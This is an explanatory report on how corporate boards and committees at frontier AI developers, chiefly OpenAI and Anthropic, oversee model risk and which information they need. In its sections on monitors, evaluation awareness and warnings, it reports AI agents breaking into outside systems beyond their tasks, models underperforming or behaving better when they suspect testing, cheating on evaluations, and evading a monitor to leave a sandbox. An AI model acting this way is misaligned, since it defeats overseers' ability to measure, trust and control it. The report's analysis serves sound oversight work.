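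- On safety and security, directors of the commercial company must consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' returns.

The last term is stricter than the balancing Delaware law requires of public benefit corporations. If OpenAI's directors discuss delaying a risky model, they are not supposed to consider the lost revenue. The attorneys general could bargain for this because a charity owned the business. No official had the same leverage over Anthropic, which was never a charity.

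The committee can stop a release, but OpenAI does not necessarily need its approval for one. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. The committee can review the decision and demand more information, and the board can reverse it. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes the committee as having "final authority" over releases, which is true only in that it can overrule management.

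OpenAI's more recent wording is looser. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves unclear how many the committee sees. The attorneys general's term on halting models refers to releases, so it is less clear that the committee could halt a training run or stop OpenAI's staff from using an unreleased model.

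In 2024 OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, reports on monitoring after release, and regular contact with the safety and security teams. By then, the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI has not described any staff who work for the committee, so committee members probably depend on company employees to analyse the information they receive.

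### Two boards with mostly the same directors

The Foundation's board is supposed to oversee the commercial board, but the two have largely the same members. At the reorganisation, OpenAI put every Foundation director except Kolter on both boards. It has continued the practice with later appointments. For example, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, would join both. A director on both boards might vote for a product launch at one meeting and be asked to judge its safety at another.

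The overlap shrank slightly in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee but became only a non-voting observer on the commercial board. His appointment appears to meet the requirement for a second separate director a few weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself at the center from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it also means one of the government's most experienced evaluators will no longer work on the center's evaluations.

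Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He also wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. Raj noted in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano's appointment came after OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge.

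New directors rarely criticise the company so openly. His criticism suggests that OpenAI was willing to appoint someone who would argue with management, but he has one vote on the committee and none on the commercial board.

### A different board for European purposes

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. It gives a different body, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes". This subsidiary is the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU. The framework does not name these directors or explain how they would learn about a problem in a California laboratory.

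Choosing the Irish subsidiary makes legal sense because it is the company the EU can most easily hold responsible, but the choice looks weak as oversight. The Irish directors might refuse to put a model on the European market, but they normally cannot tell the parent company what to train, and the parent can usually replace them. The Safety and Security Committee has far more power, but its role in the framework is small. Staff present material updates to the committee and to the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI's legal department runs the update process. The framework also mentions legal and compliance reviews of whether the risk management teams follow it, but it gives no assurance role to an internal audit function.

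### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic considered the public benefit form insufficient because it does not make directors accountable to the public. So it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it a special class of shares, an arrangement that *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes as its main legal innovation.

The trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic's performance. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs it. Other appointees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October 2026. The trustees choose new members, as Anthropic noted when Bernanke joined, so neither the founders nor investors elect them.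 This protects the trustees' independence but makes it hard for anyone outside the trust to replace a trustee who does the job badly.

CNA reports that the trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. A blog post, *The Filing*, adds that the trust receives regular safety briefings, can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and can approve the reviewers. Those rights would be useful, because a body that approves the reviewers is harder to mislead. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead, but did not need consent from either.

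The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit points out, but it can elect and remove the directors who could. These directors make up a majority of the board, according to the share-offering filing that Anthropic made public in October 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that they hold four of the seven seats.

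HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a more complicated arrangement, in which the trust elects three directors on its own. Other shareholders elect three more, and the seven co-founders control that vote because they jointly hold a single share worth 50.1% of it. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders are likely to control that committee.

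The seventh seat matters most when the trust and the founders disagree. If the trustees conclude that Amodei is releasing models recklessly and should go, their three directors might vote to dismiss him while the founders' three vote to keep him. The seventh director, whom the trust cannot replace without the committee's agreement, would then decide. The trust can therefore rely on its majority only if the founders do not strongly object or the seventh director sides with the trust.

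Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder has more than half the votes for directors. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, so the trust's power has given a founder a say over the trust's most important appointment, even though the trust is meant to check the founders.

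### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, neither of whom works in a field close to AI research. Narasimhan is the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and the trust appointed him to the board. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and of General Motors before he became an official in the Trump White House.

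A committee of two is very small for this job. The filing's risk factors run to about 94 pages and include an incident so damaging that Anthropic could not insure against it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If one member is ill or has a conflict of interest, only one person is left to do the committee's work. Nasdaq requires at least three independent directors on the committee that oversees a company's accounts, even at a controlled company, but has no equivalent rule for safety.

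The table compares the three main bodies. Where public information does not settle a point, the entry is "unclear".

| Question | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's safety and risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members? | The Foundation's board | The existing trustees | Unclear; the trust appointed Narasimhan to the board |
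| Who are they? | Directors of the Foundation, including two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano | Five trustees from fields such as economics, health, security and physics | A drug company's chief executive and a former finance chief |
| What can they see? | Safety assessments and monitoring reports; the chair also gets the commercial board's papers | Safety briefings, according to *The Filing* | Unclear |
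| What can they stop? | Any release | Nothing directly; the trust can change part of the board | Unclear |
| Do they have their own staff? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| What do they publish? | Recommendations in 2024; no regular reports known | News of appointments; no regular reports known | Unclear |

### Internal audit and the stock exchanges

The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. A newly listed company has a year to set one up, and may hire any outside firm to do the work other than the one that audits its accounts. Nasdaq has no such rule. It proposed one in 2013 but withdrew it within months after many companies objected, often because of the cost.

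Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, joining Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nasdaq does not require listed companies to have internal auditors. Companies of this size usually have them anyway, partly because federal law makes managers report on the controls over their accounts, but auditors hired for that purpose mainly check financial records. Neither Nasdaq nor the New York Stock Exchange requires anyone to check whether researchers tested the right version of a model, so a safety committee that wants this done has to ask for it.

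### Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI

Among the other developers, Microsoft has most clearly assigned AI oversight to a board committee. Its environmental, social and public policy committee oversees the company's work on responsible AI, a broad term that covers fairness and privacy as well as catastrophic risk. The committee's other subjects include sustainability and public policy, so the dangers of an AI model could easily end up as one item on a long agenda.

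At Alphabet, Google's parent, the audit and compliance committee has traditionally reviewed the company's major risks. In 2024 the board opposed a proposal to add AI oversight to that committee's charter, and shareholders voted it down. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance, as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust violations. That committee would be well suited to overseeing frontier AI, although the lawsuit did not concern AI safety. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers decisions about dangerous capabilities to internal councils, which are part of management.

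Meta has an audit and risk oversight committee, but Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes. Directors who opposed him on a model release would risk their seats. In 2025 Nvidia's board had only the three standard committees, for audit, pay and nominations. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so its directors may see the models it publishes as a sideline.

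SpaceX's share offering in June 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In its 2025 safety framework, xAI planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks, but that would not itself establish board oversight. Any committee of SpaceX's board would also have to consider the company's rockets and satellite network.

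All of these companies except Microsoft signed the White House accord. The signatories could probably meet its January target for a board committee meeting by adding the accord to an existing audit committee's agenda. This would be quick, and the members would already know how to question auditors, but people chosen for their knowledge of accounts may not recognise a weak safety test. OpenAI and Anthropic already have committees they could use instead, although OpenAI's belongs to the Foundation rather than to the company that sells the models.

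### Could these bodies stop a model?

Critics disagree about whether the special bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic have too little power or too much. A legal scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) thinks they have too much. He argues that OpenAI's directors harmed both investors and safety by dismissing Altman in 2023, since the board members who cared about safety are now gone. In his view, the people who now guard the mission are no more constrained than those directors were. If he is right, a committee with a veto needs rules for using it, such as what evidence it must have and whom it must consult.

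Most criticism of Anthropic concerns its founders' power. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust can hold the company to account on safety only up to a point. Anthropic answers in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that their votes protect it from investors who would put profit first. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and they must agree among themselves before they can use their shared vote. Their control will eventually end. If the company that holds the founders' share has fewer than three of them left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share is cancelled.

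These are reasonable protections against outside investors, but they do little if the founders misjudge a risk. The founders are under commercial pressure too. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and a long pause in releases would make those bills much harder to pay. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell, says in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

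The criticism about expertise applies more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Kolter and Christiano can read an evaluation and spot what is missing from it, which most of Anthropic's trustees and committee members cannot do, though they bring other experience. Anthropic points out that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and a drug company's chief executive knows what it is like to hold back a product while waiting for evidence. That experience would be most useful if the committee also had a technical adviser who did not report to management.

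No public record shows either company's special body stopping a model. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that his committee could ask for releases to be delayed until safeguards were in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the model had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI presents this as the company's own decision, and it may well have been. Dario Amodei likewise announced in his own name, on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. A chief executive who chooses to wait is using management's power, and the delay would be evidence of board oversight only if directors or trustees had pressed for it.

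A veto can matter even if nobody uses it, because managers who expect a refusal may fix the problem first or never ask. But a committee that would approve anything looks the same from outside. Christiano's standard of verifiable behaviour suggests a modest remedy. Each body could publish, once a year, how many decisions it reviewed and how often it asked for changes or delays. These counts need not reveal anything about a model's weaknesses.

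## What a board committee needs to be told

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but it relies on others to tell it when there is a reason to. The White House accord lists who should report to a developer's board committee but not what they should report. The closest thing to an official list of what to report is in the EU Code of Practice, which specifies what a company must tell the AI Office about each model. Bank regulators have worked on the same problem for longer, and their experience suggests that directors can receive many documents and still not know how much risk the company is taking.

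### Ten items and the decisions they serve

Information belongs in a board paper if it could change what the directors do. At a frontier developer, at least ten items meet that test.

| Item | What management should state | What the committee decides with it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates | The probability and severity of each systemic risk, beside the board's limit | Whether a model may go ahead |
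| Test results | Scores, the version tested and the known weaknesses of the test | Whether the evidence is good enough to rely on |
| Safeguards | How often each one works and how much activity it covers | Where to spend money on protection |
| Internal deployment | Which unreleased models staff use, for what, and what those models can reach | Whether to restrict internal use |
| Incidents and near misses | What happened, why, and whether the repair is finished | Whether to pause work or order an investigation |
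| Exceptions to the safety framework | Each departure, who approved it and when it ends | Whether to accept or reverse it |
| Safety staffing and computing power | What the safety teams asked for and what they got | Whether to change the budget |
| Dissent among experts | The strongest objection, in the objectors' own words | Whether to hear from them before deciding |
| Capabilities expected within six months | Which risk thresholds new models may cross, and when safeguards will be ready | Whether to start on safeguards now or slow development |
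| Overdue audit findings | How serious and how late each one is, and which executive is responsible | Whether to press that executive or replace them |

Directors can understand several of these items without technical knowledge. A director who learns that the safety team asked for 1,000 chips and received 300 can ask why without knowing what the team meant to run on them. Similarly, if an audit finding is overdue because management has moved the deadline for a serious repair three times, directors can learn something about management without understanding the repair.

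A single exception to the safety framework may be sensible, for example when researchers replace a faulty test with a better one, but a long list of exceptions would mean that the framework no longer governs what the company does. Some of those exceptions might also be illegal under California's SB 53.

Dissent matters because executives normally bring the board one recommendation, which hides how divided their experts were. If two of the five biologists who reviewed a test thought it was too easy, directors should read the objection in their own words, because the executive who overruled them is unlikely to put their case at its strongest.

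Internal deployment has become a more urgent concern. On 30 November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote to the prime minister about it. According to Inc. Russia, the letter warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. In August, Claude models did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. These figures rest largely on the developers' own estimates. The institute is concerned that AI will produce more code and experiments than people can check, so companies will hand the checking to other AI systems. A committee could therefore ask what share of AI-written work people have reviewed, and whether that share is falling.

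The timing of incident reports matters as much as their content. Samwald and colleagues give signatories of the Code two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the authorities, once they know or have good reason to suspect that their model was involved. Signatories have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying itself out of the company, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A committee that meets every quarter will hear about these incidents after the regulator does unless it has asked for urgent notice. Near misses can trigger a fresh risk assessment under the Code but have no reporting deadline, so a board has to ask to be told about them.

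### The EU's Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code set out the contents of the Model Report, the safety document that signatories must give the AI Office for a new model. Measure 7.6 covers updates, and Measure 7.7 covers when the AI Office gets access. These measures don't require the company to show the document to its directors. But the company has to write it anyway, so a committee can ask for a copy with almost no extra work for the company.

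Much of a Model Report describes how the developer built the model, how the model is supposed to behave, and how people use it, including any use in building or overseeing other models. The most valuable part for a board is the reasons for proceeding, which Measure 7.2 requires. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it has left for error, and list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

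Suppose a developer argues that novices who used its model did no better on a biological-weapons test than novices who used a search engine, and that only vetted customers can use the model without filters. The argument would fail if someone connected the model to laboratory software that made up for novices' lack of skill, or if the company gave everyone unfiltered access. Directors who accept the argument then know to reconsider their decision if either happens.

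Measure 7.3 requires the test results themselves, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test. The developer must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, along with any runs that shaped its view of a risk. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

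Random selection stops the developer from choosing the runs that look best. Five samples will usually reveal a badly flawed test. If the graders mis-scored half of the runs, the chance of finding at least one of them in the sample is about 97%. Rare behaviour is much harder to detect this way, because something that happens in 5% of runs will be absent from the sample more than three times in four.

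The developer's six-month outlook describes how it intends to develop the model further, how later models may differ in their capabilities and tendencies, and which new safeguards it plans. The safety framework must include the company's forecast of when a model will exceed the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached. A board can compare the two to see whether the new safeguards are due before that happens.

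A Model Report must also include any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must explain why the Code permits that.

The developer must update the document when it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification has been seriously weakened. The Code's examples include the following:

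- One of the listed conditions for failure has occurred.
- The model has gained abilities through further training, new tools or more computing power in use.
- People are using the model in a materially different way.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one, which could be another company's.
- New evidence suggests that the original tests were unreliable.

| Situation | Deadline |
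|---|---|
| New model | The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market |
| Deliberate change to a model on the market | The developer finishes the update before releasing the change |
| Other grounds for an update | "A reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of them |
| The company's most capable models on the market | An updated report at least every six months, with exceptions |
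| Update approved inside the company | The AI Office gets it within five business days |

A developer can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is less than a month from release, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. A developer can also deliver a report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately supplies an interim version with the reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risk landscape.

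The loosest of these deadlines applies to unexpected bad news, when directors most need a firm one. A committee could set its own deadline, for example ten days. It would also need sources other than the Model Report, which describes a model and so need not mention an under-resourced safety team, an overruled expert or an overdue audit finding. Lapses in following the framework go into a separate yearly assessment.

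### Making the board's limit checkable

Risk estimates are of little use to directors who have never said how much risk they will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation SaferAI, describes how to set a risk tolerance and connect it to things a company can measure.

They would prefer a tolerance that combines probability, severity and time, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in economic damage. Where the harm is hard to price, the board can describe a scenario and quantify only its probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a far stricter limit for aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about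 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

A company can't directly measure a 1% annual chance of disaster, so it needs substitutes. A key risk indicator is a measured quantity that signals how large a risk is, such as a model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A key control indicator signals how well a safeguard works, such as the number of conversations a month in which users get round the model's restrictions, or the level of protection against theft.

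The company then joins the two in an if-then rule. In an example invented by Campos and colleagues, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench requires "security level 3", the third of five levels of protection against theft defined by researchers at RAND, to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Once the board has set the tolerance and the score, they determine the required protection. If the company cannot reach that level, it has to stop development until it can.

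This gives a committee three specific things to check: what the model scored, whether the score triggered a rule, and whether the protection is in place. The weak point is the link between a 60% score and a 1% chance of disaster. It comes from expert judgement, for instance a survey in which specialists give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are hard to establish with present methods. Directors should ask for a range and for the assumption that matters most, and be suspicious of a single precise figure. They should also ask when an indicator needs replacing, because once every new model scores near 100% on a test, the test can't show any further rise in risk.

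Developers' published frameworks fall far short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from the SaferAI method. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition, and several companies judged their risk relative to competitors' practices. If every company did that, the industry could become more dangerous without any company exceeding its limit.

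These scores cover published promises, so a company might have a precise tolerance that it keeps private. SaferAI also scored the companies against its own demanding method. Still, a director at a company whose limit is "severe harm" has nothing to compare a risk estimate with.

The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each of the main systemic risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. But a tier can be defined entirely by capabilities, and the board can't learn from such a tier how much risk the company is prepared to accept.

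### How 95% can become 19%

Figures for safeguards need particular care, because a safeguard can work very well but cover only a small part of the company's activity. The following example is invented.

A developer uses an automated monitor to watch for harmful actions by AI agents working inside the company. The monitor catches 95% of harmful actions in tests, and the developer reports that figure to the board. But the monitor is connected to only 40% of the agents' activity, and staff escalate only half of its correct alerts to someone with authority to act.

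Suppose 100 harmful actions occur, spread evenly across all activity. The monitor checks 40 of them. It caught 95% of test cases, but real cases are usually harder to recognise, so it catches at most 38. Staff pass on half of those, so at most 19 reach a decision-maker. The 95% in the board paper is accurate, but it doesn't account for the actions that the monitor never checked or that staff didn't pass on.

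The same arithmetic shows where to spend money.

| Change | Harmful actions detected, out of 100 | Actions that reach a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 19 |
| Improve the monitor from 95% to 99% | About 40 | About 20 |
| Extend coverage from 40% to 80% | 76 | 38 |
| Escalate every correct alert | 38 | 38 |

Extending the monitor to more systems would double the number of harmful actions that someone can stop, and so would hiring people to deal with alerts. Improving the monitor itself would barely help, but an engineering team will be tempted to do that first because the problem is interesting and has a visible score.

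Assuming an even spread is generous, because an agent that can tell which systems nobody is watching may concentrate its harmful actions there, and the true figures would then be lower. Independent evaluators have begun to separate the parts of this calculation. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) distinguishes two claims that a developer would have to prove, that monitors cover all internal use and that they would detect an agent acting against the company.

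Even the detection rate depends on how the company runs the monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security exercise in which one OpenAI model checked records of violations by another. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the other model's actions, but 51% when it could also read the full written reasoning, perhaps because a plausible explanation made the violation look innocent. OpenAI did not explain why detection fell or state how many records it compared. A committee told that a monitor misses 19% of violations should ask under what conditions that rate was measured and whether the company runs the monitor under the same conditions.

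### When the model suspects a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that such models may do worse on purpose when testers measure a dangerous skill, or behave better than usual when testers look for misconduct. Either behaviour would make a model look safer than it is.

AISI published new figures on 2 December 2026. According to a Chinese news report on them, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

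Models seem less suspicious in ordinary use than in tests, which makes their suspicion during tests matter more. OpenAI examined six models in November 2026. Exame reports that, depending on the model, they voiced suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex sessions OpenAI analysed (Codex is its coding agent). Such a test mostly shows how a model behaves when it thinks someone is checking, but the company's customers and staff mostly use it when it doesn't think so.

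A model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it would have anyway, so the 96% does not mean that 96% of the results are wrong. A narrower measure from Anthropic counts audit transcripts where signals inside the model link its awareness of a test to a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached 43% on this measure, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A board also needs to know how, and how much, the awareness changed behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this.

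The caveat in a board paper should therefore state the share of runs in which the model showed signs of suspecting a test, how its behaviour differed between those runs and the rest, and what monitoring of real use has found. If the model showed suspicion in nearly every run, too few other runs remain for a comparison, and management should tell the committee that the test provides only weak evidence of safety. Bad results remain more informative, because a model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test gives the board good reason to worry.

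Testers also cannot rely on a model to write down its suspicions that it is being tested. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models it had tested could manage only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari notes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

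Cheating distorts results too, usually by making a model look more capable than it is. AISI has found models cheating in its capability evaluations, and treats the number of cases it detected as a minimum. A score is easier to interpret when testers report these problems alongside it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports the limits of the institute's alignment tests alongside the results.

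### What banks learned about risk data

In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many large banks could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower or trading partner failed, because different departments held the figures in different systems. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, responded in January 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (BCBS 239).

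BCBS 239 contains 14 principles, 11 for banks and three for their supervisors. A bank's risk data should be accurate, complete, up to date and adaptable enough for the bank to answer unexpected questions. Its risk reports should be clear and useful to their recipients. Completeness means capturing every material risk across the banking group, and identifying and explaining any gaps. A developer that followed this principle could not report the 95% in the invented example without the 40%.

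The principles also give the board a job. Directors decide what they need to see, and should tell management when the reports fall short.

The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply. In a progress report of November 2023, the Basel Committee found that only two of the 31 banks it assessed fully complied with all the principles, and no principle was fully in place at every bank. Old and fragmented computer systems were a major cause. The other 29 banks fell short despite having money, experienced supervisors and ten years to do the work, although partial compliance does not mean that their boards were uninformed.

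A frontier developer's risk data can be scattered, even though the company has newer systems and far fewer products than a global bank. One team may hold the test scores, another the agents' activity logs and a third the records of security incidents. To apply the adaptability principle, a committee could ask, without warning, for a list of every unreleased model that can reach the internet, and note how long the answer takes.

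The US Federal Reserve issued guidance on board effectiveness in 2021 for bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. It expects an effective board to direct senior managers to provide the information it needs, with enough scope, detail and analysis for sound decisions. It also expects directors to help set the agenda and to seek information outside regular meetings. When the Federal Reserve proposed the guidance in 2017, it warned that directors who do not manage the flow of information can be overwhelmed by its volume and complexity.

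### Too much information

Google's safety report on its newest large model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), shows how easily a director of an AI company could miss important information. The report is 217 pages long, while the model card, a shorter public summary, is 14. The newsletter writer thezvi, in a piece also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but often could not tell what the scores meant. Less than a page covers whether the model recognised the tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and deliberately underperformed on them. Google wrote the report for the public, and its directors may get something better. But a part-time director who received 217 pages a week before a meeting would probably miss that passage, which affects how much weight the surrounding results deserve.

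Cutting the paper to ten pages solves this only if those pages contain what the directors need to know. One way to choose the content is to report in full on every indicator that has crossed its threshold and give each of the others a single line. Campos and colleagues suggest that developers keep a risk register that lists the owner, indicators, safeguards and planned actions for each risk. Staff could produce the summary from that register without writing a new account each time. The committee can also employ a technical adviser to read the full documents and mark the passages that directors should see. BCBS 239 adds the step of periodically asking recipients whether the reports are useful.

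### Management's choice of what to show

Shorter papers also give management more control over what the committee sees, because the person who decides what to leave out usually works for management. Campos and colleagues add that managers at every level have reasons to pass on good news, so even senior executives may hear only a small part of what matters for decisions about risk.

Selective reporting can be hard to spot when each figure is accurate. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that Google compared the new model sometimes with one older model and sometimes with another, so that the new one always came out ahead. Whoever reports a rate can also choose its denominator. AISI tested whether models told to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment for running software, could do so without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the most weakly protected version, Mythos 5.2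 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, 凤凰网 reports, while earlier models stayed below 15%. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. The 45% is a better measure of what the model can do, and the 16% of what happened overall. An executive could show the board only the 16% to reassure it, or only the 45% to seek a larger security budget.

The committee is best protected if it chooses the measures before it knows the results. Management can propose a new measure, but has to explain why and report the old one beside it for a few quarters. Fixed measures go out of date and staff learn to work towards them, so the committee should review the list every year. The committee can also borrow from the Code by asking for random samples of raw test output and a log of what has changed since the last paper. A list of tests that the company planned but did not run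 would help too, because the reported scores won't show that a test was skipped.

Directors also need at least one source of information that the chief executive does not edit. The chief risk officer and the head of internal audit can each meet the committee without other executives present, and the committee can invite a researcher who disagreed with a decision to explain why.

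## How warnings reach the board and where they stop

At a frontier developer, the first people to notice a problem are usually researchers or on-call engineers, several levels below the directors. Their warnings can fail to reach the board. The two best-documented cases are both from OpenAI. In November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. In July 2026, the company's AI agents broke into another company's systems, about six weeks after an OpenAI team had seen early signs of trouble.

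### Five routes and how they fail

Most news reaches directors in scheduled reports. Researchers write up their results, managers combine them, and an executive presents a summary each quarter. Everyone along the way has to shorten the account, and doubts are easy to cut. If four managers in turn each keep a doubt in the report four times out of five, the board will hear it only about 41% of the time, even though nobody meant to hide anything.

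Escalation triggers get warnings to the board faster. A trigger is a rule that specifies an event, who must be told about it and how soon. For example, a company could require staff to tell the committee's chair within a day if a model gets onto the internet without permission. Triggers fail when nobody foresaw the event, or when they depend on a word like "serious" and the person interpreting it can see only part of the problem.

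The heads of risk and internal audit can warn the committee directly, and they will do so more freely if the chief executive can't dismiss them or cut their pay for it. But they can only warn about problems they know of, so direct access to the board doesn't help if engineers never tell the chief risk officer about a problem.

Staff reporting channels, such as anonymous hotlines, let employees go around their managers. OpenAI announced a hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024. Two months later, journalists revealed that the company had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms and said it had never taken back anyone's equity, but employees who expect such treatment have little reason to trust a hotline. Hotlines also work better for accusations than for doubts, because an engineer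 who notices something odd in a log may not consider it misconduct. California's SB 53 guarantees only that directors of large developers see certain staff reports once a quarter.

Directors can also talk to staff directly. They may hear things that management left out, but what they learn depends largely on whom they happen to meet, and the employee takes a risk by talking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company had earlier given him a formal warning for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

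### What OpenAI's former directors say they were not told

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. She also said Altman had not told directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could not tell how well those processes were working.

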